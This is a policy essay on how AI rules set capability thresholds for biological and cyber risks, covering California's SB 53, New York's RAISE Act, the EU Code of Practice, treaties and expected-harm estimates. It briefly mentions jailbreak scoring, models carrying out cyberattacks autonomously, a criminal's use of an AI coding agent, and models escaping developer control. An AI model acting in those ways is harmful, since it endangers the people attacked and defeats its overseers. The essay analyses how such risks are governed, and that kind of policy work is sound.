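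Third, an adaptive approach needs clear conditions for changing the rules. Anthropic has started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreaks, which could provide some of these conditions. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same. The scale would also apply to the drafting companies' own models, so a body such as CAISI should score serious cases.

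An adaptive approach should also include conditions for widening access. For example, a company could promise to open a model to more users once maintainers have patched 80% of the critical flaws the company reported, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The time limit would stop a few overloaded maintainers from delaying access for everyone. But a company in a hurry could reach 80% sooner by reporting fewer flaws, so outsiders would have to check the count.

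Stated conditions make an adaptive rule more like a fixed threshold, because the company or official gives up some freedom to decide each case. The numbers in those conditions can still change as patching speeds up or attackers improve, if whoever changes them publishes the reason before the next model is ready for release.

None of this works for open-weight models after their release, because nobody can monitor their users or withdraw access. Officials would have to test such a model before its release and assume that users will remove its safeguards. The August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, although Chinese companies keep releasing ones that are nearly as capable as the best American models. American officials can't make those companies submit their models, but they could test each one on the day it is released and warn defenders about what it can do.

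## How laws and international agreements treat the two kinds of risk

International law has banned biological weapons since 1975 and chemical weapons since 1997, but no treaty bans cyberweapons. Laws about AI models still mostly put help with CBRN weapons and help with large cyberattacks under the same rule, although some define the cyber part more narrowly.

### Weapons treaties and cyber norms

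The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins as weapons. It does not list forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but only in types and quantities that have a peaceful use. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar test, so a factory may make a toxic chemical for industry even though a government may not make the same chemical for war.

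These bans depend on purpose, so they still apply when someone invents a new poison. The chemical convention also has lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection, and members can change these lists. After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, members took about 20 months to agree to add the family of nerve agents that the attackers had used, although using those agents as weapons was already illegal. The convention therefore combines a fixed ban with adaptive rules for monitoring it.

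A ban does not guarantee compliance. The chemical convention has its own inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing it. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological convention with an AI verification system, a promise Fluegel (2025) calls unexpected.

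International law has different rules for different CBRN weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while its other members promise not to acquire them. A newer treaty bans them outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. No treaty bans governments from having radiological weapons, although one makes it a crime for individuals to use radioactive material for terrorism.

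Cyber operations by governments come under general law, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and the laws of war. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, added 11 voluntary norms for peacetime, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. A government that breaks one of these norms may face criticism or sanctions, but breaking a norm does not in itself violate a treaty.

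Treaties on cybercrime are binding, but they mostly require governments to punish certain acts. Members of the Budapest Convention of 2001 must make it a crime to break into a computer without permission. They must also act against people who make or sell tools designed mainly for such crimes, with an exception for authorised security testing. That exception is necessary because attackers and computer owners can use the same tools to find flaws. A complete ban on cyberweapons would have to distinguish between these uses, and inspectors would have no factories to visit to check compliance.

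The weapons treaties apply to AI companies only indirectly, because they bind governments, which then have to pass laws for the people under their authority. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Someone who used a chatbot to build one would already be breaking the law almost everywhere. But an AI company usually cannot see a user's purpose, and the treaties do not limit how much virology a model may explain. Even a total ban on biological weapons therefore does not set a capability threshold for AI.

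### The 2023 executive order

The clearest example of a stricter number for biology comes from an American order that is no longer in force. In October 2023 President Biden required companies to report to the government when they trained very large AI models. The order measured size by the number of calculations used in training:

| Type of model | Training calculations above which a company had to report |
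|---|---|
| Most models | 10^26 |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^23 |

The biological threshold was 1,000 times lower than the general one. ESM3, a protein design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 calculations to train. That was ten times the biological threshold but 1% of the general one.

The order set no lower threshold for models with cyber skills, probably because these skills come mostly from large models trained on ordinary text and computer code. Biological design models are small and specialised, so the general threshold would have missed them. This difference is a good reason for a separate biological threshold, but it is unrelated to how long vaccines take to develop.

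A company whose model crossed either threshold could still release it, but had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and how the model had done in safety tests. These duties covered both help with CBRN weapons and powerful cyberattacks. The thresholds were provisional, because the order required the Commerce Department to replace them and then update them regularly.

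Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists it as defunct. The main American and European laws that followed keep compute thresholds for general models but set no lower threshold for biology. A model the size of ESM3 falls below all of these thresholds, which matters if Kaelber is right that specialised design tools are a bigger biological danger than chatbots.

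### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk".

The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

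- given expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The law requires the same amount of harm for CBRN and cyber risks, but a different role for the model. A model's expert help with a nerve agent is covered. If a person directs an attack on a power grid throughout, the cyber clause does not seem to apply, even if a model gives equally expert help. The criminal's attacks on 17 organisations with an AI coding agent might have been outside the definition for this reason, and they probably also did far too little damage to qualify.

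This difference could exclude some of the worst cyberattacks. A foreign intelligence service would want its officers to supervise an attack on a water system, and their supervision could put the attack outside the definition. SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as well as models that carried one out.

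SB 53 also excludes information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the uplift baselines in company policies. Because other AI models don't count as sources, a company cannot excuse dangerous advice on the grounds that a rival's chatbot already gives it, which prevents some risk creep.

SB 53 fixes the amount of harm but lets each developer choose the capability thresholds that would warn of it. These voluntary thresholds gain some legal force because the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework, hides a serious incident or makes false statements about its risks. A company can still loosen a threshold, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This partly addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that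 companies weakened their commitments without explaining why.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to interpret this standard, but it was a legal limit on release. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature then agreed on changes that removed the limit and brought the law close to California's, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

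New York's amended law gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had applied its biological and cyber thresholds, which the public cannot easily tell from the company's framework.

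CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The history of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act fits this pattern. The pattern also helps explain why state laws have no fixed capability threshold for biological weapons. Legislators mostly wrote into law what the largest companies were already doing, and those companies set their own thresholds.

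### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as "systemic risks", which developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess and reduce. Neither is among the uses of AI that the Act bans outright, which include social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. The Act presumes that a model is one of the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can change this number as technology develops, and can also include a model below it if the model is capable enough.

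The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes the first two in almost the same words. A model creates a CBRN risk if it makes attacks or accidents significantly easier or more damaging, and a cyber risk if it does the same for large, sophisticated cyberattacks. Unlike California's law, the Code covers help to a human hacker as well as attacks a model carries out by itself.

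The Code requires a company to define measurable levels of each risk in advance and decide which ones are acceptable. At least one level must be beyond what its models can currently do. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model. The Code sets the procedure but lets the company choose the thresholds, subject to questions from the Commission.

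Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents differ by the type of harm:

| Harm that a model may have caused | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, basic rights or the environment | 15 days |

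A company could therefore have eight fewer days to report a disabled power grid than to report a fatal poisoning. The argument from slow defences would suggest the opposite, since early warning of a contagious germ is so valuable. Infections that doubled every five days would quadruple in ten.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine developers that refuse. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

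The table compares the three sets of rules whose definitions are closest to one another:

| Rules | CBRN harm | Cyber harm | Who sets capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with a weapon | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Making attacks or accidents easier or worse | Making large, sophisticated attacks easier or worse | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |

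### Bills in Congress

American companies still face no general federal safety standard for frontier models. The June 2026 executive order covers cyber abilities but sets up only a voluntary process. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate asking for compulsory independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government, not AI companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

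*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to check companies' work. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, goes furthest. It would place government testers inside companies, require models to meet government standards, and allow limits on how fast a developer's models improve.

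An earlier text of Trahan's bill used the same harm figures as California. In July, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Its penalties were much tougher than California's and could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

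A single regulator could still set different requirements for biological and cyber skills. The SAFE AI Act would leave much of that choice to officials, which makes it more adaptive than a law with thresholds written into it. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by two to eight months, so several generations of models could spread before the standards applied. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to stop a model almost immediately would reduce this problem.

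Congress also has to decide whether federal rules would replace state ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls this one of the main disputes over another draft, the Great American AI Act. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that states stay free to legislate outside cybersecurity, loss of control and CBRNE (CBRN plus explosives). Even in those three areas, it wants states to keep full authority until Congress has put a strong federal framework into effect. It groups cyber and CBRN risks together because both affect national security.

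*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British rules. Three of them are that nobody has defined the harms and the acceptable level of risk, that there is no power to stop a dangerous model, and that stronger safeguards are needed before a release that cannot be undone. Such safeguards would matter for open-weight models with either biological or cyber capabilities.

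### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to future machines smarter than people.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangers, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems.

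The accord treats cyber, biological and chemical risks the same way. It creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so for now they choose the thresholds. An auditor can tell whether a company's controls work as intended, but that is of limited use if the company designed them to do too little.

The accord promised outside audits. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

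### The appeal for a ban on AI-made biological weapons

Six days before the accord, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the UN Security Council about the dangers of their products. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons. Stanciuc (2026) treated this request as the main news of the meeting in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*. Amodei also asked for ways to verify what models can do, and for common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse.

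This comes close to the view that biology needs a fixed threshold and other risks need more flexible rules. But Amodei has not argued for separate testing systems. In a June essay, reported in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*, he proposed compulsory third-party tests for both cyber threats and biological weapons. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks of either kind.

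A new ban would repeat much of the existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already covers biological weapons however they are made, so a government that used AI to make one would be breaking it. The ban could add a duty to ensure that models cannot help private users make them. Countries would then have to agree on how much help is too much and how to check a model that its developer keeps secret. The convention has had no inspectors for half a century, partly because germs are easy to hide and have many peaceful uses, which is also true of biological knowledge in an AI model.

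Governments disagreed about whether to set global rules for AI. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that companies could not be left to prevent disaster alone. He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected new global governance structures that would constrain AI. A ban could begin without the United States, but most leading developers are American.

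The next month OpenAI published separate proposals for cyber risks in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which asks governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as abilities grow and people learn from incidents. It describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI may help defenders more than attackers, and calls for governments to require developers, the services that run models and their customers to secure the systems they control. Together, Amodei's appeal and OpenAI's proposals resemble the division between a fixed rule for biology and adaptive rules for cyber, but they came from rival companies and were not parts of one plan.

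### Calls for international red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, agreed in Beijing on a set of red lines, which are things that AI systems should never do or be used for. One was that no AI should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Another was that no AI should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously.

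These two lines differ in the same way as the clauses in California's law. A model crosses the first line by helping a person, but it crosses the second only if it can act by itself. Claude Mythos Preview may already have crossed the second in AISI's tests, and a strict ban on models with that ability would have taken it away from the defenders who were using it to repair Firefox.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters, distinguishes better between the two kinds of risk. It suggests several possible red lines and leaves governments to negotiate the final list. Its examples include a ban on deploying AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction and a ban on the *uncontrolled* release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The second ban would still allow vetted defenders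 to receive access in stages.

The campaign asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Governments have a poor record so far, since the February 2025 summit in Paris ended without the thresholds they had planned in Seoul. The American reply to Amodei made an agreement by the deadline even less likely. Other campaigners want to limit AI progress as a whole. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe one such public movement, Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

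### One hazard scale for several harms

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy paper from November 2026 that the Washington Sun put online, proposes replacing companies' thresholds with a single government scale. It names no politician, agency or organisation as its author, and it is not a government policy or a bill.

The paper proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. One scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners with full access to models and buildings would then work inside the leading companies to check that the safeguards matched the risk.

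The scale is based on two existing systems for classifying facilities. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by whether an accident could do significant harm beyond the site, across the site or only close to the accident. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes four biosafety levels for laboratories, the highest of which is for dangerous germs that can spread through the air and usually have no vaccine or treatment.

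Biosafety levels already take the state of defences into account. An AI hazard scale could do the same by ranking help with an untreatable virus above help with a curable disease, and help with an attack on irreplaceable power equipment above help with an attack on a website that its owner can restore overnight. Slow defences would then lead to stricter safeguards whether the risk is cyber or CBRN, without a separate rule for CBRN.

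The paper does not say how many levels there would be or how officials would compare a cyberattack with an epidemic. Testing the scale against real incidents would also work much better for cyber risks than for biological ones, and six months leaves little time for laboratory trials to make up for that.

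## Arguments for and against one adaptive approach to all harms

A government could make all its rules for AI misuse adaptive, fix them all in advance, or fix only the rules for CBRN weapons. It could also use one procedure to set a separate limit for each harm, as the November hazard-scale paper suggests. The table shows how each policy might treat models that help with three kinds of attack.

| Policy | A contagious virus | Attacks on web browsers | Attacks on old water-plant equipment |
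|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive rules everywhere | Limits that officials review regularly | The same | The same |
| Fixed thresholds everywhere | Limits that apply once a model passes a set test | The same | The same |
| Fixed for CBRN, adaptive for cyber | Limits that apply once a model passes a set test | Limits that officials review regularly | Limits that officials review regularly |
| One procedure, different limits | Strict, because the harm is large and vaccines are slow | Looser, because patches arrive quickly | Strict, because repairs can take years |

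### Adaptive rules everywhere

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying on restrictions on AI models. They are replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

Supporters of one adaptive approach to all harms mainly object that restrictions on AI would not last. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons were costly, but governments could partly enforce them because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material, the main techniques are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To stop an AI capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary online access, and perhaps even where researchers could work. If someone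 then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could fail suddenly, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Engineers defended the internet against worms by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at patching, not by restricting access to computers. Free tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have existed for years, and they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems.

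For biological risks, Kapoor and Narayanan would put controls on the physical steps of an attack. Companies would screen orders for synthetic DNA, officials would track dangerous materials, and trusted experts would test the controls for gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

This argument is about where to put defences, and it does not by itself show that every rule should be adaptive. But if restrictions on models work for only a few months, there is little reason to make them permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan accept some delays, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

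They want a stronger justification for a restriction if it responds to harm nobody has yet seen, burdens companies instead of attackers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 arguably did all three. A biological threshold that Congress debated and passed would avoid the last problem.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to reduce harm after a dangerous ability has spread. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or deters it, defence stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. For a cyberattack on a power grid, the paper's examples include international agreements on prosecuting attackers, AI that finds and patches flaws, and backup power for hospitals. The equivalents for an epidemic would be DNA screening, masks and vaccines.

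Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeat a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. This is close to a full adaptive system because it covers defences as well as models.

Biological risks are the hardest for an adaptive approach to handle. Developing a new vaccine or building a national stockpile of respirators would take longer than the few months by which open-weight models now trail closed ones. A government that began to adapt only when a dangerous closed model appeared would therefore probably not finish before open-weight models had caught up.

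Controls on physical steps are among the quicker biological defences, but they depend on laboratory work staying difficult. Anterola and colleagues point to AI systems that plan gene-editing experiments for non-specialists and others that use smart glasses and robots to help with laboratory work in real time. None of these systems has been shown to take someone all the way to a weapon, but they are a reason for governments to keep checking how much protection the physical steps still provide.

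Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, which is especially dangerous if the damage is irreversible. Society took decades to act on smoking, for example, even after its harms were widely understood. They therefore want adaptation to complement limits on models, and recommend staged release to allow more time to adapt.

Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that governments should start on the slow defences now, without waiting for a dangerous model. They are right, but as their own essay explains, governments may not do so because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A president acting alone can restrict a company. If a government neither limits the models nor pays for the defences, the public gets no protection. Temporary limits on models that help with contagious germs would therefore be a sensible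 part of an adaptive system, at least until the other defences exist.

### Fixed thresholds everywhere

Supporters of fixed thresholds worry that commercial pressure will lead companies to loosen any limit they can reconsider. The same pressure applies to cyber risks as well as biological ones, so a limit agreed in advance could help with both.

Anterola and colleagues add that if one developer adopts a loose threshold, or one that nobody can check, its rivals are under pressure because they lose business by being stricter. They propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders can test, with companies still free to adopt stricter ones.

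A fixed threshold becomes harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. According to Bernardi and colleagues, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. A threshold set at a given level of ability might cover five companies at first, then hundreds, and eventually private individuals.

One solution is to regulate only the most capable models at any time. This keeps the number of regulated developers small, but older models are no longer covered once better ones exist. That may be acceptable for models that can find browser flaws, if defenders have patched most of those flaws by then, but much less so for models that can help with a virus that still has no vaccine.

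Fixed rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

A legislature could reduce this danger by giving each threshold an end date. For example, a threshold could bind companies for two years and then lapse unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons. Companies would lobby hard before each renewal, but they could not reopen the threshold whenever they had a new model to sell.

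Voluntary thresholds have had the opposite problem of being too easy for companies to revise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two thresholds updated since the previous report, one for novel biological and chemical weapons and one for AI that automates AI research. An end date would help with a law that nobody revisits, but a company's own threshold needs a minimum period before it can be changed.

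### Fixed thresholds for CBRN and adaptive rules for cyber

The best argument for this division is that adaptive rules work when mistakes show up early and do little harm. Criminals attack computers every day, so a regulator can see which attacks succeed and tighten a rule that is too loose. Sophisticated biological attacks almost never happen, so the first clear evidence that a biological rule is too loose could be an epidemic.

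Anterola and colleagues consider the difference in evidence between cyber and biological risks a difference in kind. Researchers can check estimates of cyber risk against records of security flaws, break-ins and simulated attacks. They have no comparable record of how often people attempt sophisticated biological attacks, how often those attempts succeed or how many victims there are.

But the most destructive cyberattacks are rare too. Records of thousands of stolen passwords reveal little about an attack that would cut off a country's electricity for months. And developers of DNA screening software can test it every month and correct its mistakes. The argument from experience therefore supports fixed thresholds for some cyber risks and adaptive rules for some biological measures, as does the argument from slow defences.

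Attacks can also combine the two domains. For example, an attacker could hack a chemical plant's control system and release toxic gas. A model that helped might have too little chemistry capability to cross the CBRN threshold, while the cyber rules might permit its hacking capability because most targets can be patched. An assessment of the whole attack would then identify a danger that both rules missed.

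Companies could take advantage of unclear cases. For example, an AI agent that writes code to run a protein design program is using a programming skill for a biological purpose. If the cyber rules were looser, its developer would have a reason to call this a cyber capability.

Supporters of separate rules can answer that a regulator need only apply the stricter rule whenever both might fit. That would settle the cases of the chemical plant and the protein program. It would not help with old water-plant equipment, which is purely a cyber risk but can take years to repair. Lawmakers could make an exception for such equipment and give it a fixed threshold. After several such exceptions, though, the rules would depend on the size of the harm and the speed of repair more than on whether the risk was cyber.

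### One procedure, different limits

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, then estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high.

If the same limit on harm applied to every risk, even a little help with an untreatable virus might exceed it, while much more help with browser attacks might be acceptable because vendors patch browsers quickly.

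Whether a regulator limits each risk separately or limits their total also matters. US space regulators used to limit the risks from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total barely changed, but a launch company could now accept more of one risk if it reduced another. An AI regulator would likewise have to decide whether a company could offset a higher biological risk with a lower cyber risk.

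A limit on harm within 12 months could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Limits on the percentage increase in harm can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues point out that the same percentage rise means far more additional deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. Because cyberattacks are common and biological attacks are rare, a single limit for both has to measure the absolute increase in harm.

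Choosing that limit would be difficult. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Many regulators therefore use two limits. They forbid an activity if its risk is above the upper limit. If the risk is between the two, the company must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

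### Expected harm

The formula that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks can also compare them with biological ones:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose one model leads to 2,000 extra cyberattacks a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is 2,000 × 0.05 × $1 million = $100 million a year. A second model leads to one extra biological attack every ten years, which has a 1% chance of success and would do $100 billion in damage if it succeeded. Its expected harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × $100 billion, which is also $100 million a year.

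A limit based only on expected harm would treat these two models the same. However, officials would expect about 100 successful cyberattacks in the first year, so they would soon notice if that estimate was badly wrong, but they would expect only one successful biological attack in 1,000 years.

Now suppose the biological attack really has a 10% chance of success. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year, ten times the estimate. Yet there would still be about a 90% chance of a decade without a successful attack, compared with 99% if the original estimate was right, so officials would learn very little from ten years without one.

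A common procedure can handle estimates that nobody can check by requiring a larger safety margin for them. For example, a regulator could compare the limit with a pessimistic estimate instead of the middle one. This would usually mean stricter limits for biology and for rare attacks on power grids.

### The estimate for cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (likely range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divided this among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much the model would add to the cost of each if anyone could use it.

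Their largest figure is for phishing and stolen accounts. They assume 80 million attempts a year without the model and 20% more with it, or 16 million. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year. It changes greatly with how the developer releases the model:

| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
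|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare their damage total with the $1 billion figure in California's law. The comparison is rough because the law refers to a single incident, while their total adds up many small ones. To keep the total below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. They present this as something for auditors to measure, since nobody has shown that any current system of vetted access achieves it.

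The total is a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous, because almost three-quarters of it comes from common crimes such as phishing. By the same method, a model that could not complete any attack on the simulated network would still add $49.9 billion, about 50 times the $1 billion limit. Applied literally, that limit would also have ruled out public access to much weaker models.

The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI prevented half the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, so Anterola and colleagues argue that the harm from public access would still be far above the limit.

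Most of that remainder depends on assuming that 60% of the extra sophisticated attacks on companies would succeed, which was Mythos Preview's success rate on the simulated network. The paper's second estimate for this kind of attack, based on the chance of success at each stage, is only 8.4%. Using it would reduce the remainder to about $2.8 billion. If cybercrime also costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, the remainder falls to about $0.6 billion, which is below the limit. All three of these assumptions would have to be favourable to get below the limit, but the case against public access is less secure than it appears from the headline total.

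Many of the inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own judgements, so the calculation is most useful for showing what to measure next. A regulator would particularly need to know how often attackers pass identity checks, get around safeguards or steal accounts.

### A cyber trigger, but no biological number

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that does not depend on the dollar estimates. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole 32-step attack on the simulated company network. No model had done this before 2026. They think the difference between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding is easier to defend than a figure such as 5%.

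Testers would have to fix the conditions in advance, including how much text the model could process. Raising that limit tenfold improved models' results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that failed the official test might therefore succeed for an attacker who let it process more text.

Anterola and colleagues' rule applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero. They want this condition to prevent one lucky success from deciding the result, but with the Clopper–Pearson method they chose, it requires only a single success.

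The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would cross the threshold in about 18% of tests with ten attempts, but in about 87% of tests with 100. A regulator could instead require the lower end to be above 5%. That would prevent most false alarms, but the regulator would have to defend the choice of 5%, and the original rule was meant to avoid such a choice.

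The proposal also has higher levels for models that find unknown flaws or break into well-protected systems by themselves. Outsiders could already run the basic test, but no authority could yet make every company act on the result.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues used the same formula but could not produce a number. They divide an attack into six stages. Some mainly require information, and others require materials and practical skill. Most existing tests measure the information stages. No single test is hard enough for current models, accepted by independent experts and broad enough to cover the whole attack.

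Suppose that, in a simplified two-stage attack, 40% of attackers can make a workable plan and 1% of those can do the laboratory work. The chance of completing both stages is 0.4%. If AI doubles success at planning, the overall chance rises to 0.8%, but if it instead raises success in the laboratory to 10%, the overall chance rises to 4%. A large improvement on a planning test can therefore add much less danger than a smaller percentage-point improvement in practical skill.

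A simple chain can also make an attack look harder than it is. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Anterola and colleagues do not know how many such alternatives attackers have.

One proposal is to ask a varied group of experts how much AI helps at each practical stage, then run many simulations based on their answers. Extra safeguards might apply if at least a tenth of the simulations showed AI more than doubling the overall chance of success, mainly through the practical stages. Nobody has yet gathered the estimates needed for this.

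The same method therefore led to a clear, testable threshold for cyberattack and to expert judgement for biology. This reverses the usual proposal of fixed thresholds for biology and adaptive rules for cyber. Fixed thresholds are easiest to write where good tests exist, and for now most of those tests are in cybersecurity.

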